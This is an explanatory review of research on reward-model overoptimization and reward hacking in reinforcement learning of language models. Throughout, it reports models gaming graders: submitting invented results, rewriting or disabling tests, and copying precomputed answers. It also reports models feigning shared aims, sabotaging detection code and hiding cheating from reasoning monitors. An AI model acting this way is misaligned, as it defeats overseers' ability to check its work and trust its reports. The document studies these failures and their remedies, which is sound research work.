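When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, developers want to know how long they can train before the answers get worse. Measuring this directly would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used RL to train a language model on a proxy's scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

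They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence:

KL = average of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here y is an answer written by the trained model, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The average is over many answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and 2.3 if the typical answer has become ten times as likely. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that this curve fitted the gold score:

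R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting model. The constant α describes how quickly true quality rises as the model moves away from its starting point, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy. To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1, and d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β times this distance. Dividing the formula for R by the gain at the peak gives a rule that holds for any α and β. At x times the best distance, the model keeps a share x(1 − log x) of the maximum gain:

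| Distance relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | −30% |

On this curve, stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the gain, while going to twice the best distance loses 39%, so stopping early is safer when developers are unsure where the peak is. They can't find the peak by watching the reward, because the proxy score is still rising when true quality starts to fall. They need fresh human ratings, or some other test that training doesn't optimise.

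A KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to that starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A better reward model helps more. With larger proxies, α stayed about the same and the gold scores improved, which implies a smaller β in this formula. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

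Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from RL, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it didn't over-optimise more. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. But the comparison involved only two sizes, and both models may have been capable enough to find the same flaws in the reward.

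Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true score on average, so training would never lower the true score. The decline means that the proxy's errors depend on what the model writes, and that training pushes the model towards answers the proxy overrates.

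*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

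√( the smaller of log M and K )

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to a million doubles log M. Leaving constants aside, developers could double the KL limit, but the gain would rise by only about 41%. A fixed limit is therefore too strict when there is a lot of data and too loose when there is little. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so neither study covers how a model might fool a human judge.

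### Does RL teach language models to cheat?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned by RL alone. Both had to process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct files, all of which they could do honestly. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

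The gap is far too large to be chance, but RL isn't the only difference between the models. R1-Zero also didn't get the fine-tuning that teaches a released model to follow instructions, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Other companies' models showed a similar pattern, from 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 11.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

But some models trained with RL rarely cheat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a cheating rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. Thaman describes RL as one part of the Claude models' training, which also aims at safety and helpfulness.

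Low rates on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Thaman made harder versions with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but with the same shortcuts available. All 13 models in the study cheated more on these, including the following:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
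| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance, but the pattern across all 13 isn't.

### Which shortcuts does training strengthen?

RL arguably shouldn't favour cheating over honest work. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time. Both earn the same reward. If training only removed the rejected answers, the ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones would stay at eight to one. Hacks would then make up 11% of the trained model's answers, and the tendency to produce them would come from pretraining.

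In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show why real training can depart from this. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In one version, each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in another, all 64 had the same one. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed, but the share ended at 16% on average when they were the same.

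The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. Training on a problem makes a wrong answer more likely everywhere if that problem's checker accepts it, and less likely if the checker rejects it. If a wrong answer works on only one problem, training on the other 63 makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

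The 16% figure is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so by itself it is weak evidence that training strengthened the shared hack. The evidence was much clearer at a higher learning rate, where the share of hacks rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

If this carries over to large models, RL should strengthen tricks that work on almost any programming task, such as switching off the tests, more than tricks that work on only one. Which faults developers repair would also matter. In the multiplication experiment, repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The better repairs target mistakes that the model makes on many problems.

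How often a model succeeds honestly also affects gaming. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that scored them. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. After about ten training steps they turned to solving the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message, and cheating became the dominant behavior.

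To test whether the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward for honest solutions, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to cheating. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them honestly without returning to cheating. Developers can therefore reduce the incentive to cheat by choosing problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly, which also give it more to learn from.

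Some shortcuts take longer to emerge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight experiments the trained model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then strengthened both. In the slowest case, the odds of the feature appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. A training run that shows no gaming after 200 steps may therefore still develop it later.

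On a medical test, a model trained with an unbiased judge improved from 42.8 to 47.4, while one trained with a judge that favoured self-praise fell to 36.1.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any notion of being graded. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model does what the developer wants whenever the grader rewards it.

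Their method changes what a model believes about its grader:

1. They make two copies of the model and fine-tune each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers.
2. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents say the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same task. If they behave differently, their beliefs about the two authorities must have caused the difference, and its direction shows which authority the model follows.

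In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in an RL run that included no safety training. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
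|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents also made the models more honest simply by mentioning honesty so often, but this can't explain the difference between the two copies.

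They also tested harmless coding-style preferences, such as which kind of loop to use. Over the RL run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so RL hadn't simply made it more obedient to everyone.

These results concern one training run and unreleased versions of the model, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the work, adds that a reward-seeking model needn't cheat, since it may behave well whenever it thinks good behaviour will be rewarded. A good score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence about such a model, because it may only be doing what it thinks the test rewards.

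### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew could be gamed. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

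The model seems to have learned more than how to pass tests. Training that rewards a shortcut the model understands is forbidden may also strengthen a general willingness to break rules. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats the experiment with open models, because outsiders have no access to Claude's parameters or training tasks. Some of the effect appeared in those models too.

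One of Anthropic's remedies, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. If the instructions allow a shortcut, taking it isn't disobedient, so rewarding it shouldn't teach the model to disobey. Changing a single line of the prompt cut misbehaviour other than cheating by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the vulnerable tasks.

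The method takes almost no effort, but in that experiment the model still cheated, and the method only stopped the cheating from spreading. In related work, Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating together with prompts that asked for it, and the model didn't learn to cheat. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts.

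On August 31, 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance. It repeated the point in September, in its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic also reported that biased reasoning, one of the problems behind the incidents, had become less common in successive models, which it suspects is due to better training environments. But its tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe.

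### Removing the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to make cheating impossible or useless. Thaman did this by hiding files that contained answers, protecting the scoring programs, checking intermediate steps and rejecting submissions in the wrong format. Across all 13 models, the share of cases in which a model took a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so the changes didn't make honest work noticeably harder.

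In one of the original tasks, o3 had to search a large log file, which takes about eight steps. It found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two steps. After Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the search itself.

Hardening takes engineering time for every environment developers use, and it blocks only the exploits that somebody has thought of. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. The study tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't measure how hardening would change what a model learns. The benefit could be larger during training, where every successful shortcut makes the next one more likely.

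Wu and Tang tried to discourage cheating while leaving the loophole open. They used pairs of sentences about honest work and shortcuts to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with taking shortcuts. During RL, they reduced the reward for any answer that showed the pattern strongly. This cut one model's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, compared with 31.6% when another language model penalised suspicious answers.

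But when the same model was trained without permission to rewrite the tests, it cheated only 2.5% of the time after it was given that permission. It also solved 15.2% of the problems honestly, compared with 12.0% for the model trained with the penalty. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Their method is more useful for shortcuts that developers don't know about or can't block.

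### Changing the reward or the updates

Developers can't harden a reward that stands for good writing or good advice, because no program can check it. The health technology company Sword Health has tested a different approach. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe Dynalize, which adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then write a rule against one of them. A smaller model checks every answer against the current rules, and the reward becomes

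reward = score from the reward model − 0.5 × (number of rules broken)

A rule no longer applies once the model stops breaking it. In training for mental health counselling without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Neither word is harmful in a single answer, so a judge that evaluates answers one at a time could easily miss the repetition.

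The researchers also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits they had found and training again from the start. The new reward model was just as easy to exploit, mostly in different ways. This suggests that developers can't fix a reward model once and optimise against it indefinitely. The main overhead of Dynalize is the extra model that checks every answer, and it can catch a habit only after the habit has appeared.

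Other researchers leave the reward alone and restrict how RL can change the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During RL, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. With ordinary RL, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps, and by the end of the second pass through the data it solved no problems when the loophole was absent.

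Both studies also report how good the model was at its best point during ordinary training, so it is possible to see how much developers could gain just by stopping in time:

| Task and measure | Ordinary RL, end | Ordinary RL, best point | With the remedy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (benchmark score) | 3.39 | 3.69 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (benchmark score) | 56.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics (true reward) | 0.00 | 0.505 | 0.51–0.53 |

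In the first two rows, stopping at the best point would have brought 60% or more of the benefit of Dynalize. In the third, it would have brought nearly all the benefit of restricting the updates. Early stopping is a strong alternative that takes little extra work, provided developers have a trustworthy test for when to stop. The remedies are more valuable when no such test exists, or when cheating begins while the model still has a lot to learn.

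The mathematics result is preliminary because it comes from one small model, and the method requires clean examples. Results for such methods may also depend on the test. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering training towards solutions where small changes to the parameters have little effect, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. They report that this prevented a model from exploiting a language-model judge. In the test by Deng and colleagues, this approach only delayed the cheating. The true reward was 0.39 after one pass through the data, compared with 0.19 for ordinary RL, but it fell to zero after two passes.

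### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

Models that reason in writing often write that they are about to cheat. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the shortcuts came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. Penalising such statements in training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 20% of the time and cheating always works. Success earns a reward of 1, and a monitor that reads the reasoning subtracts 0.5 if the model mentions cheating. The average rewards are:

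| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheating and saying so | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheating without saying so | 1 | 1 |

The penalty applies only to cheating that the model mentions, so the model earns the most by cheating silently. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by hiding its plan. Hiding the plan requires no intent to deceive, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

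*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, March 2025) describes a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to end programs before the tests could run or to make the tests skip themselves. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, while one given only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers added the first monitor's verdict to the reward, the model largely stopped writing about cheating but often went on doing it, which made that monitor much less useful.

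Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

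Dynalize avoids the most direct form of this problem because its rules apply to the model's replies, not its reasoning. The internal pattern that Wu and Tang penalise could be more vulnerable, because a model might learn to cheat without producing it, just as OpenAI's model learned to cheat without writing about it. Wu and Tang found that the pattern itself hardly changed when models learned to cheat, but they checked this in training without the penalty.

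Developers can still use a model's reasoning to find faults in their environments. If the model writes that it will skip the tests, they can protect the tests and continue training without penalizing what it wrote.
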